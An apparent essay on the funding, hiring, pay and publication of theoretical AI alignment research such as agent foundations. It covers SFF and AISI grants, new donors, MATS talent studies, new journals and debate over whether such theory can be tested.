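| CORAL | Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | $140,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | How learners form concepts | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | Natural abstractions | $258,000 |
| David Lorell | Natural abstractions, often with Wentworth | $230,000 |
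| James Payor | Logic and agents; formerly at MIRI | $202,000 |
| **Narrow group** | | **$1,667,000 (4.9%)** |
| PIBBSS | A mixture of theory and experiments | $1,014,000 |
| Timaeus | Singular learning theory, tested on neural networks | $276,000 |
| Topos Institute | Mathematics for describing complex systems | $220,000 |
| Live Theory | How AI might change the way people build theories | $128,000 |
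| **Broad group** | | **$3,305,000 (9.6%)** |

The grouping of recipients is a judgement, and the percentages depend on it. Without PIBBSS, which also supports interpretability, the broad group's share falls to 6.7%. Adding Kulveit's group in Prague, which received $706,000 and does some theory, raises it to 11.7%. The table excludes MIRI's $1,607,000 grant because most of MIRI's work is now communication and policy. That grant almost equals the total for the six recipients in the narrow group.

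The total also includes much besides AI research. SFF recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which works to prevent the misuse of synthetic DNA, and $783,000 for a centre that supports journalism about AI. Theory's share of the money for technical AI safety must therefore be higher than its share of the round. The narrow group received more than FAR AI and METR combined ($1,467,000), two well-known organisations that mostly run experiments or test models.

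SFF funded theory in 2025, but the sums were small. If a theorist costs $120,000 a year, $1,667,000 pays for about 14 people for one year.

Theorists also did fairly well from SFF's faster route, the Speculation Grant. Individual "speculators" can approve these early payments before a round is fully under way, and most recipients have the money within a month, while a full round takes six to eight months. Early payments made up about 37% of the narrow group's money, compared with about 21% for the round as a whole. Payor had already been awarded $210,000 this way, slightly more than the evaluators later recommended, and SFF kept the larger figure. For a researcher living from grant to grant, getting money five months sooner can matter as much as the amount.

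Twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, divided the money. Six sat on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track and three on the Fairness Track. The Freedom and Fairness tracks have their own themes, but the recommenders crossed these boundaries so often that SFF considers the labels less meaningful than it intended.

Each recommender draws a curve for every application, estimating how much good the next dollar would do depending on how much the applicant already has. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders to decide how much money to entrust to each. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns, each giving to the applicant for whom they think the next dollar would do the most good. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their curves, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts. SFF also adds an artificial recommender that uses the average of everyone's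 curves.

| Source of the recommendation | Total directed | Narrow group's share | Broad group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $14.97m | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Freedom Track | $13.99m | 4.9% | 15.4% |
| Fairness Track | $1.8m | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all recommenders | $3.58m | 9.6% | 9.6% |

The Main Track panel included Soares and Bourgon, who were leading MIRI when it closed its theory team. The panel nevertheless directed $634,000 to the narrow group, including $251,000 to Eisenstat, a former member of that team. MIRI is the receiving charity for half of Eisenstat's grant. SFF does not publish individual recommenders' choices, so the other four members may have been mainly responsible for these grants.

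PIBBSS has the most lopsided result of the ten. The Main Track recommended $12,000 for it and the Freedom Track $1,002,000. The panels' choices affect each other, so the size of this gap doesn't measure how much more highly one panel rated PIBBSS than the other did.

Suppose two recommenders have $100,000 each. Recommender A values a $100,000 grant to a theory institute at 9 and one to a policy group at 6, while B values them at 8 and 7. Both value a second $100,000 for the institute at only 2. If A chooses first, A funds the institute. B then compares 2 with 7 and funds the policy group. The published table would show that B gave the institute nothing, although it was B's first choice.

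Something like this may have happened to PIBBSS. The average recommender also gave it nothing, perhaps because few evaluators were enthusiastic or because the Freedom Track had already met most of its needs. Finding out would require the original curves. Recommenders may publish their own, but SFF does not publish them all.

Some dependence on particular evaluators is intentional, because SFF designed its process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. If a committee of six ranked proposals by their average score from 0 to 10, a theory proposal that got a 10 from one member and a 1 from each of the others would average 2.5 and lose to a safe proposal that everyone scored at 5. Under SFF's process, the member who gave it a 10 could fund it from their own share of the money. This suits theory well, since few people understand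 any given theoretical agenda and even fewer are excited by it.

The drawback is that a theorist's income then depends on who sits on the panel that year. The three Freedom Track members supplied about 65% of the broad group's money, and a different three might have preferred other projects. Theorists could lose most of their support in the next round even if their work was just as good. However, SFF lets recommenders publicly oppose recipients, and while some opposed two others, none opposed any of the ten in the table.

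SFF offered most of PIBBSS's grant, $994,000, as a matching pledge. PIBBSS would get a dollar from Tallinn for each dollar it raised elsewhere by 30 June 2026. Only $20,000 was guaranteed, and PIBBSS had already received that as a Speculation Grant. Timaeus chose a matching rate of 75 cents per dollar raised, so it had to raise about $275,000 to claim its full $206,000.

Applicants who accepted a pledge got a boost in the evaluation, because SFF's software counted the outside money that the pledge might bring in. Nobody in the narrow group had a pledge. An institute with a fundraiser and a list of past donors can use such an offer much more easily than a mathematician working alone. But theorists without pledges were not badly off. Excluding pledges from the whole round raises the narrow group's share from 4.9% to 6.8% and lowers the broad group's from 9.6% to 8.2%.

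### The Alignment Project

Britain's AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to correct the field's priorities, with £15 million (about $20 million) from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. That category is much narrower than the totals Coefficient Giving reports for all its technical safety and security work. Transformer, a news site, gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy.

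UK AISI wrote in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. It wrote a set of questions for each academic discipline so that specialists could go straight to the relevant part. In *Our priority research areas*, it arranged these sets roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, starting with information theory, so a mathematician new to AI finds something familiar at the top. Open Philanthropy's call had instead steered most applicants towards experiments on language models.

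AISI received more than 800 proposals from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. AISI funded 60 proposals, about 7.5% of those submitted and about 59% of those shortlisted.

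The innovation criterion favours theorists with unusual ideas, but the feasibility and actionability criteria count against those who cannot yet say what the finished theory will be used for, which is the position Altair describes. The help given to shortlisted applicants probably favours academics who are new to AI safety, because they may have good mathematics but little practice explaining how it would make AI safer.

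The fund is now £27 million, an average of £450,000 for each of the 60 projects. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The average would pay a junior theorist for several years, far longer than a typical personal grant would.

Five of the projects illustrate what AISI counts as alignment research. Stanford's department of management science and engineering announced two of them. Ben Van Roy will develop a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned and catastrophically dangerous AI system, which is clearly formal theory. John Duchi leads a project on what data an agent needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences. This could involve a lot of mathematical statistics, but the announcement does not describe the methods.

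UK AISI highlighted three other projects. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of rules, incentives and information to AI systems, including how an AI's behaviour changes when its designers make it remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might let researchers predict what kind of model a training run will produce. They will test it at a meaningful scale. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to act as little like an agent as possible, checks them.

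At least two of these five are mainly theory, a much higher share than is usual in the field. The departments and AISI chose which projects to publicise, so the same proportion may not hold for all 60. None of the five is agent foundations in MIRI's sense, though AISI has also funded Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. AISI seems to have found theorists by widening the subject to include economists, statisticians and physicists who already had university posts. A former MIRI researcher with no university affiliation would gain much less from this than Van Roy does.

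The support may also prove temporary. When UK AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it promised to open the next round that summer. By August, the website of *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, although AISI still expected to offer other academic grants. Irving had left AISI by then to start Resolution, but AISI gave no reason for the change of plan.

### New money in 2026

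Theory's largest funding gain in 2026 came from Coefficient Giving. Its $160 million for Resolution is about 48 times what SFF recommended for the whole broad group a year earlier, though only part of Resolution's work will be theoretical. Coefficient Giving chose Resolution's founders and Jacob Tsimerman through direct contact, which may become the usual method. lukeprog, who works there, explains that it closed a request for proposals because many critical gaps had attracted no good applications, and it wanted staff free to look for people who could fill them. This helps theorists whom the staff already know or have reason to seek out, such as a Fields Medalist, but those unknown to them lose a way to apply.

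Grantmakers' limited time also affects which theorists get money. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. If they had to distribute $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million.

If a $100,000 grant to a theorist takes 10 hours to assess and a $10 million grant to a new laboratory takes 40, the theorist's grant takes 100 hours per million dollars and the laboratory's takes 4. A busy grantmaker would need to think each dollar given to the theorist was much more valuable before choosing to spend time on that grant. This puts theorists at a disadvantage even when grantmakers have no bias against theory, because theorists tend to need small grants, which take more time to assess per dollar.

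The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round, using the same process that funded theorists in 2025. The actual amount may well be higher, since every general round since late 2022 has exceeded its estimate, according to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. SFF also set aside $6 million to $12 million for rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. None of these pays for alignment theory, although the last might appeal to Soares and Yudkowsky.

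The fund scheduled its main results for September and the others for November. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi, 2026) describes the round from the inside. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, has evaluated applications for SFF four times and sat on the Freedom Track in 2025. In 2026, Zvi had more money available and thought the opportunities were much better. But more than 200 applications remained after the first filter, and SFF asks recommenders to spend only 30 hours on a round, which is about nine minutes per application, including discussion. Zvi routinely spends longer, sometimes several times as long, and still thought the process was breaking down.

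An evaluator with nine minutes may be able to recognise a good organisation with a track record but can't follow an unfamiliar proof, so they will probably judge a theorist by reputation or by what a friend thinks of the work. This favours established people like Wentworth over newcomers, and it is a weakness of SFF's otherwise friendly process.

**Lightcone Commons** is a new platform that Oliver Habryka's organisation, which runs LessWrong, opened to extend SFF's method to other donors. Applicants answer four questions and can change their answers later. Evaluators may recommend people who never applied, and they can ignore applications outside their subject, which deals with the overload Zvi describes. Donors see nearly all the evaluations before committing money. When several want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round.

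Habryka's team expected the first round to distribute about $20 million, and Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* reports that the team has now decided those grants. At least one participant was looking for theorists from the start. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, by a donor who is distributing a private backer's money through the platform, names Kosoy, Wentworth, Ngo, AFFINE and PIBBSS (under its newer name) among those whose work fits the strategy. The donor is mostly not excited by tests of models, interpretability or control, and dislikes theories of machine learning that have no clear route to aligning superintelligence. That dislike would rule out some of the theory that Open Philanthropy preferred.

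This donor's method is close to the opposite of AISI's. Someone who has already done good work without being asked has a better chance than someone with a good application, and a short call usually follows. Most of the grants will be under $50,000, which would fund one theorist for part of a year, so they suit individuals and tiny organisations.

Lightcone Commons pays evaluators 2% of the money donors entrust to them. An evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000 whether the money goes to one laboratory or to 25 theorists at $40,000 each, though the second choice takes much more work. This gives evaluators a mild reason to avoid the small, neglected projects the platform wants to find. The pro-theory donor has offered to pass the fee on to grantees.

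**Companies and their shareholders.** Some of the new money is of little use to theorists. Thinking Machines, a company that develops AI models, offered safety research grants of up to $50,000 each in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), but it pays them in credits for its own model-training service. Someone trying to prove a theorem mostly needs a salary and has almost no use for the credits.

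The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American nonprofits that provide local services, arts or journalism. None of that money is intended for alignment theory. Paul Christiano, a member of the Foundation's board, now leads the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely, according to Rob Wiblin's introduction to Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Christiano's seat is no evidence that the Foundation will pay for theory, but it means at least one board member would not need an outside expert to explain it.

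Anthropic's shareholders could give far more. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company's stock-market debut valued it at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their stakes, or $112 billion. One ten-thousandth of the founders' promise would be $11.2 million, more than three times what SFF recommended for the broad group.

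Little of this money has reached anyone yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and donors are also considering global health and animal welfare. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit best known for work on controlling untrustworthy models, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That is slightly more than SFF recommended for all its recipients in 2025. New donors who follow Coefficient Giving, the largest existing funder, would send more money to organisations like Redwood. Zvi expects many of them to choose safe, easily explained projects by default and to miss the odd or small ones, which include most theory projects outside Resolution.

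Some people hope that better models of grantmaking will relieve the shortage of evaluators. In October, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 456* asked readers who knew the field to assign values to about 80 possible accomplishments in AI safety. A second survey asked them to predict the blogger's own answers. Comparing the two should help distinguish real differences in outlook from noise caused by carelessly chosen numbers. The aim is to model parts of AI grantmaking and perhaps one day automate them.

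This could help theorists if their work lacks support only because nobody has time to read it. It would help much less if the people answering the survey have no clear idea what a theoretical result is worth, because a model fitted to their answers would reproduce their uncertainty or prejudices. Theory is also harder to put on such a list, because the most important accomplishment may be one that nobody can describe yet.

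Part of the wider debate in November was about what would happen if AI companies lost most of their value. Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely a fall of about 80% was within two years. One commenter quoted an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn, Moskovitz, and the AI companies' employees have much of their wealth tied to AI. Another comment suggested that this might be tolerable, since safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled.

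For theory, the opposite is more plausible, because a long stall is one of the cases in which Kidd thought agent foundations would be most useful. Suppose a donor holds $100 million in AI shares and plans to give a tenth of it to theorists. If the shares fell 80%, the gift would drop from $10 million to $2 million just as the theorists' work became more valuable. A donor who wants them to keep working through a crash would have to pay them several years in advance or keep the money meant for them in something other than AI shares.

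## How hiring and publication affect the choice between theory and experiment

Many AI safety researchers never apply for a grant because an employer pays them. If employers mostly want people who run experiments, the field will consist mostly of experimentalists, even if grantmakers spend wisely. Publication could have a similar effect, since researchers need published work to show their next employer or funder.

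### What AI companies publish

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and assigned each to the category of research that fitted it best.

| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
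| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 |
| Model organisms (simple models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 |
| Risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 |

The safety by design category covers agent foundations, AI systems with mathematical guarantees, and computer emulations of the human brain. Together they accounted for two papers, or 2.5% of the total.

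Theory's true share was probably somewhat higher. Formal work on why trained agents might seek power falls under power-seeking, and theoretical work on debate falls under human feedback. Delaney and colleagues also relied partly on safety-related words in titles, so they missed papers such as DeepMind's *Melting Pot 2.0*, which is about cooperation between AI agents. They could easily have missed a pure mathematics paper for the same reason. They counted only published papers, though companies have commercial and security reasons to withhold some research.

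They then asked how each kind of research affects a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Training models on people's judgements, which began as a safety technique, helps with all three because it makes chatbots less offensive, less likely to break the law and much more helpful. Safety by design does badly on all three. The public hardly notices speculative long-term research, regulators can't order a breakthrough, and a new foundation for AI won't improve this year's products while present methods keep working.

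Interpretability fits this explanation less well, because it came second even though its commercial benefits are indirect. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may matter more in this case than general corporate incentives. A company whose leaders liked theory could presumably support it too.

The companies also neglected some kinds of experiment. Delaney and colleagues found few or no papers in three areas, and expected little change there: safety by design, model organisms, and interactions between AI systems. The last two are largely experimental. A company that builds a deceptive model to study it may alarm the public, give regulators a reason to act, and weaken its defence if a product later causes harm. The incentives Delaney and colleagues describe therefore discourage any research that is commercially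 useless or embarrassing, which includes most theory and a fair amount of experimental work.

The account of incentives is informed reasoning from outside the companies. Delaney and colleagues used it to predict somewhat more company research on control, honesty, power-seeking and the removal of dangerous knowledge. Repeating the count for the period since July 2024 would show whether they were right.

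Companies do employ theorists, including some at DeepMind who wrote *From AGI to ASI*. The Alignment Journal, a new publication, lists two more among its editors and advisers. Benjamin Van Roy, the Stanford professor with a grant from AISI, also leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields Medalist, is a researcher on OpenAI's safety team. All of them had established reputations before these companies hired them, so their jobs are weak evidence about the prospects of a new graduate who wants to do theory.

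Some people often claim that more than half of the field's talent, weighted by ability, works at the leading AI companies, and they worry that company incentives then influence what the whole field believes about how hard alignment is. The claim is an impression, and it depends heavily on the weighting. If companies employed 30% of the roughly 620 technical researchers in the 2025 count, each company researcher would have to count for 2.3 times as much as a researcher elsewhere for companies to have half the weighted total. If companies employed 40%, the figure would be 1.5. Judging ability by past employers also makes company researchers look very able partly because they work for companies.

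### Whom safety teams want to hire

In early 2024 MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, funders, organisation leaders and others about the people they needed. Its *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) divides researchers into Connectors, who originate ideas and link theory to experiments; Iterators, who run many experiments quickly and learn from each; and Amplifiers, who lead and manage teams.

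Almost everyone interviewed wanted Iterators. Company safety teams had long lists of experiments and needed people to run them. Small nonprofits usually exist to pursue their founders' ideas, so they had little use for someone else with ideas of their own. Nonprofits with 10 to 30 staff most needed Amplifiers. One of the study's writers later recalled that many interviewees had asked for about 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers and one or two Connectors. If the whole field hired in those proportions, Connectors would get 2–3% of the new jobs.

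Theorists would get even fewer jobs than Connectors, because most Connectors can also design and run experiments. MATS saw few openings for theory that does not start from existing ways of building AI. Universities valued Connectors more than companies or small nonprofits did but, like them, wanted Iterators most.

A reader objected, with good reason, that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking companies how many chief executives they want. The need for a theorist whose ideas would justify a new institute doesn't appear as a vacancy until somebody founds the institute.

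Connectors are also hard to recognise. An employer can compare two Iterators by their papers, their code or their speed on a programming test. Interviewees mostly trusted long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks, to identify Connectors. If three experts each spent four hours with every candidate, 50 candidates would take 600 hours, or about 15 weeks of full-time work. Grading a programming test takes almost no time. Employers with no opinion about theory could end up hiring experimenters because they take less time to assess.

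MATS responded by giving more of its places to Iterators, whom it could identify, train and place in jobs more easily. This is close to Wentworth's selection model, but the selection happens earlier, before the people MATS turns away have tried theory. MATS had a reasonable motive, since many inexperienced Connectors were applying, few employers wanted them, and training people for jobs that don't exist doesn't help them. For the Connectors it did accept, MATS warned against putting too much weight on short-term results, and it wanted the programme to work more like a residency than a bootcamp.

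John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work of running experiments. Companies increasingly want people who are both, or Iterators with exceptional judgement about what to study. That might not help a mathematician who runs no experiments. Teichman told a reader that MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up.

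The interviewees' main complaint was a shortage of senior people to supervise newcomers. They therefore hired people who needed little supervision, and trusted a strong reference from a colleague more than interviews, credentials or even publications. This reliance on references could badly hurt newcomers to theory, because only a few people can supervise work in agent foundations, so few newcomers can get a reference from one of them. It helps people who already belong to that small group, whatever they have published.

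### Pay

Advertised salaries differ a great deal, but the difference is mostly between companies and nonprofits.

| Position | Pay a year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment researcher or engineer, March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000, plus equity |
| Resolution, research engineer, in person, 2026 | $236,000–$930,000 |
| Resolution, research engineer, remote, 2026 | $141,000–$738,000 |
| Timaeus, researcher or engineer, January 2026 | $80,000–$160,000, with about 30% more for contractors |
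| One independent researcher, around 2019 | $60,000 |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), which describes the job as building and running machine-learning experiments. In an earlier version, Anthropic offered $315,000 to $340,000 and looked for people who prefer "fast-moving collaborative projects to extensive solo efforts". Altair's way of working, with books, pacing and attempted proofs, would be a poor fit.

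Timaeus' *Research scientist and research engineer roles* is the closest comparison for theoretical work, since Timaeus applies singular learning theory to alignment. The midpoint of its salary range is $120,000, compared with $425,000 at Anthropic. Over three years, the difference is $915,000 before tax, excluding equity. But Timaeus offered engineers the same range as scientists, so an experimenter who chose this nonprofit over Anthropic would give up just as much.

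Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* lists a salary of $451,000 for Resolution's senior in-office engineers. This is well within Anthropic's range, which shows that a nonprofit with a strong interest in theory can compete on salary if a donor is generous enough, though theorists' salaries might differ from engineers'. Resolution says its overall pay is well above what nonprofits and universities offer, but it won't match the shares that companies give.

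Grants are harder to compare with salaries because a grant may have to last more than a year and cover taxes, insurance and equipment. In 2025, SFF recommended grants of about $200,000 to $260,000 each for Wentworth, Lorell and Payor. Most of the grants planned by the pro-theory donor on Lightcone Commons are under $50,000, which is about six weeks of pay at the middle of Anthropic's range.

The $60,000 in the table comes from *I'm leaving AI alignment*, an independent researcher's account of a four-year attempt to enter the field. Paul Christiano funded the researcher for nine months at $5,000 a month, and two funds then turned down applications for more. The researcher knew of no alignment organisation that would hire someone remotely. They blamed neither the funders nor the field, and concluded that their results and relationships had not been strong enough. This is a clear example of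 someone leaving for lack of money, but the same could happen to someone running experiments alone.

### Who can check what

A theorist may write an excellent paper and still struggle to convince anyone that it is excellent. The people who judge papers can check different things in theoretical work than in experimental work.

| Who is judging | A theory paper | An experimental paper |
|---|---|---|
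| Conference reviewer | Whether the proof is correct, given enough time | Whether the method is sound and the comparisons are fair |
| Forum reader | Whether the assumptions look reasonable; seldom a long proof | Whether the result looks right; sometimes by repeating the test on a public model |
| Employer | Little without long conversations or a trusted reference | The code, the number of papers and the author's speed |

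Reviewers and hiring committees can't easily check whether the work will help with AI systems far more capable than today's. This uncertainty hurts experimental papers less, because a reviewer can still confirm how a particular model behaved. A theory paper's value depends mostly on whether its definitions describe real AI systems. Resolution makes a reasonable argument that proofs separate good research from bad better than experiments do, but a flawless proof can still use the wrong definitions.

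The Alignment Journal has compared the places where alignment researchers publish. According to its comparison, machine-learning conferences give too much weight to short-term capability gains, and their reviewers are rushed and weakly motivated. Traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in the alignment literature. Workshops filter poorly and don't provide the formal publications an academic career needs. Forums are fast and a few posts get intense scrutiny, but most get little expert review. The journal's founders have an interest in finding fault with the alternatives, but their criticism of forums is notable because many of the people they hope to publish write there.

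Much conceptual and mathematical alignment research appears only on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. The organisers of ILIAD, a conference for theorists, say this has helped to cause ill feeling between alignment researchers and academics. Some academics regard alignment research as sloppy and ignorant of earlier work, while some alignment researchers regard academia as slow and unwilling to face the hard problems. The organisers see substantial truth in many of these complaints. They also think the field moved towards experiments partly for good reasons, because more capable models can guide theory and make testing extremely useful.

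### MIRI's privacy policy

Theorists have sometimes made their own work harder to judge. When MIRI began its engineering programme, it stopped sharing most new research by default. *2018 in review* (2019) confirms that the policy covered MIRI's research overall. MIRI had long worried that its results might make something dangerous possible. Anna Salamon, a board member, said MIRI had tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it.

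MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) shows how little evidence outsiders then had for judging its research. MIRI's aim was "deconfusion", making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. It admitted that, for the time being, it had to recognise such progress mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations. It also guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use in the work. Soares said he had solved the original version of one problem from the agent foundations agenda and that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", since he was no longer spending much time on papers.

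Under the policy, someone who spent two years on private research in Haskell also had little to show a new employer, and only colleagues under the same policy could judge its quality. MIRI chose the policy for safety reasons, without a funder or company imposing it, so incentives explain only part of why so little of its work from those years was visible. Some work still appeared, including Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, while MIRI's engineering work remained private.

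### Venues built for theory

ILIAD held its first conference in 2024, with about 120 people, and tried to turn some of the talks and papers into reviewed proceedings. The first issue, with nine papers, came out more than eight months later. The organisers assigned reviews at random among the people who submitted, so reviewers often read work outside their expertise, but the organisers still judged the overall quality good. For the second issue, which followed the 2025 conference, they offered to pay reviewers, at an estimated cost of about $850 a paper. ILIAD planned its third conference for August 2026, for more than 100 people.

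The Alignment Journal's editors want claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A proof that any system trained in a certain way will lie under stated conditions would meet this standard, but a finding that one language model lies in 12% of tests would not. The editors also want negative results, such as proofs that a goal is impossible and attempts at formalisation that failed for a clear reason. They reject most benchmark papers without review, as well as tests of models that offer no conceptual advance, so experimenters are at a disadvantage there.

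Reviewers will probably earn $500 to $2,000 a paper. Under one proposed scale, the base payment for a 20-page paper is $500. The journal doubles that for an excellent review, adds $100 for each week the review arrives ahead of a four-week deadline, and adds $300 for a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. An excellent review two weeks early, with a summary, would earn $1,500. The summary might help theory most, because a grantmaker who can't follow a proof could read two paragraphs by a reviewer who can.

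The journal began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, so it is too new to have affected many careers. It is most likely to help university theorists, such as those with AISI grants, who need formal publications for promotion. Safety employers care more about references than publications, but papers still count elsewhere. For example, MATS looks for relevant papers and experience in earlier mentorship programmes, among other things, in applicants to its grantmaking stream at Coefficient Giving.

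The same few people also judge theory in several roles. Irving advises the journal and is chief scientist of Resolution, which hires theorists and will pass some of its money on to others. Kosoy is a senior editor of the journal, and SFF funds both her research and the journal. The journal has procedures for complaints about conflicts of interest, and advisers don't normally handle papers. But a theorist who disagrees with this group has few other places to look for jobs, funding or publication.

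Besides the theorists' specialist venue, there is one at a mainstream conference. The AAAI (2025) proceedings include a 586-page volume on AI alignment. It would be worth counting how much of that volume is theory.

### Theorists who found jobs

A single funder can quickly change employers' preferences by paying for the change. Clark reported in *Import AI 461* (June 2026) that the founders of Resolution, then called Sequent, came from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It has advertised for a philosopher, according to Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Scientist (Philosophy)*.

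Resolution has also hired an agent foundations team of Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni (Gillen, *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*). Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant all previously did theory at MIRI. The team plans to recruit experienced researchers first, then interns and junior staff, who would get something close to an apprenticeship in a field with few supervisors.

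This is the best evidence that theorists can get jobs, but it also fits the incentives view. These people wanted to do agent foundations before anyone offered to employ them together, so the change was in funding. The jobs also depend on one organisation, which currently has one funder.

Gillen thinks that this work, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally ranks slowing its development above technical research. He also worried that Resolution's plans to automate alignment research might speed up AI, and says that joining doesn't mean he endorses everything it does. Unlike Open Philanthropy, which was wary of the subject's appeal, Gillen considers curiosity useful because without it researchers can easily drift away from the deep confusions they need to resolve.

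Other researchers changed direction because their views changed. Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope of quick results from theory, and Ammann wanted more experiments, while Murfet and Duleba left other work for theory. A handful of well-known cases isn't enough to tell which kind of move is typical.

### Evidence that would settle it

Most of the evidence that pay, jobs or publication change what people work on is personal testimony. The two hiring studies summarise interviews, and the advertised salaries and company paper counts are measurements.

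MATS could improve on this by tracking its applicants over time. Suppose 30% of applicants wanted to do theory, 15% of those admitted did, and 5% of participants were still doing it two years later. The drop from 30% to 15% would suggest an effect of admissions, and the drop to 5% an effect of something later. If only 5% of applicants had wanted to do theory, neither MATS nor employers would be responsible for much of the low final share.

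These figures still wouldn't show whether people left theory for money or because they had stopped believing in it. A funder could find out by choosing 40 theory applicants of similar quality and giving a random 20 of them a salary for three years. If 15 of the 20 with salaries were still doing theory at the end, but only 5 of the others, money would be affecting whether people stay. If about 8 in each group were still doing theory, changed opinions or the difficulty of the subject would better explain why people leave.

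## Whether theory's progress can be judged, and whether there is time for it

Funders, employers and journal editors all struggle to tell good theory from bad, partly because theorists seldom have a feedback loop. Without one, people could work on a subject for decades without learning that they started from the wrong idea. Agent foundations attracts this complaint more than most theory does, and Altair has tried to answer it.

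### Altair's defence and the comparison with string theory

In *Agent foundations*, Altair grants that the work resembles neither ordinary science nor ordinary mathematics. Scientists usually observe something and look for the laws behind it. Altair thinks AI theorists face the reverse problem, because they already know the laws, namely the mathematics of computation and of the algorithms that train AI systems, and want to know what will follow. For example, they want to know what fraction of powerful systems would show instrumental convergence, a tendency to seek things like resources and self-preservation whatever the final goal. Altair believes the answer is already implied by what people know, as the answer to an unsolved conjecture is implied by the axioms, so more data wouldn't help. Altair says nobody could have worked out chemistry this way, because everyday experience fits too many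 theories of matter.

Extending the comparison with Turing, Altair argues that Archimedes could not have invented the theory of computation, because nothing in his life pointed to the idea of a computing machine, but that people in Charles Babbage's time could have, even without transistors. Two readers doubted Altair's claim that Turing wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers. One recalled from Turing's biography that he developed his 1936 theory to solve a problem in pure logic posed by David Hilbert. If so, the analogy is weaker, because Turing had a precise question to answer and Altair is still looking for one.

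The longest reply came from an anonymous reader who doesn't work in AI safety. The critic thought Altair had cherry-picked successes. People remember the mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the much larger amount that never did, and computation may be unusual in having a neat definition at all. The critic also thought Altair had plenty to test a theory on, since humans are at least partly agents and AI models are easy to question. If a theory of agency can't explain anything about either, the critic saw no reason to trust it about the first really powerful system, which may be just as messy.

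Another reader listed ideas that began as pure thought, including Einstein's on simultaneity, and pointed out that people forget most experiments too. The critic answered that scientists later tested those ideas and threw out the wrong ones. Someone who can't think of a relevant experiment has no way to find out that a theory is wrong for its purpose.

Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory. String theorists study energies that no experiment can reach, and agent foundations researchers study idealised superintelligent systems. Showell thought neither field makes testable predictions about anything people can examine now. Altair replied that the aim is a theory of agency in general that can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Altair constantly worries about whether assumptions match reality, but has no theory ready to check. Altair has worked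 on this for a little over three years and would not be surprised if it took a few more. Showell would like to see the predictions when they exist.

Both sides accept that theories must eventually be tested against evidence, but they disagree about how long a theorist may work before that happens. This is awkward for funders, because in the fourth year a theorist who is close to a testable claim can look the same from outside as one who will never have one.

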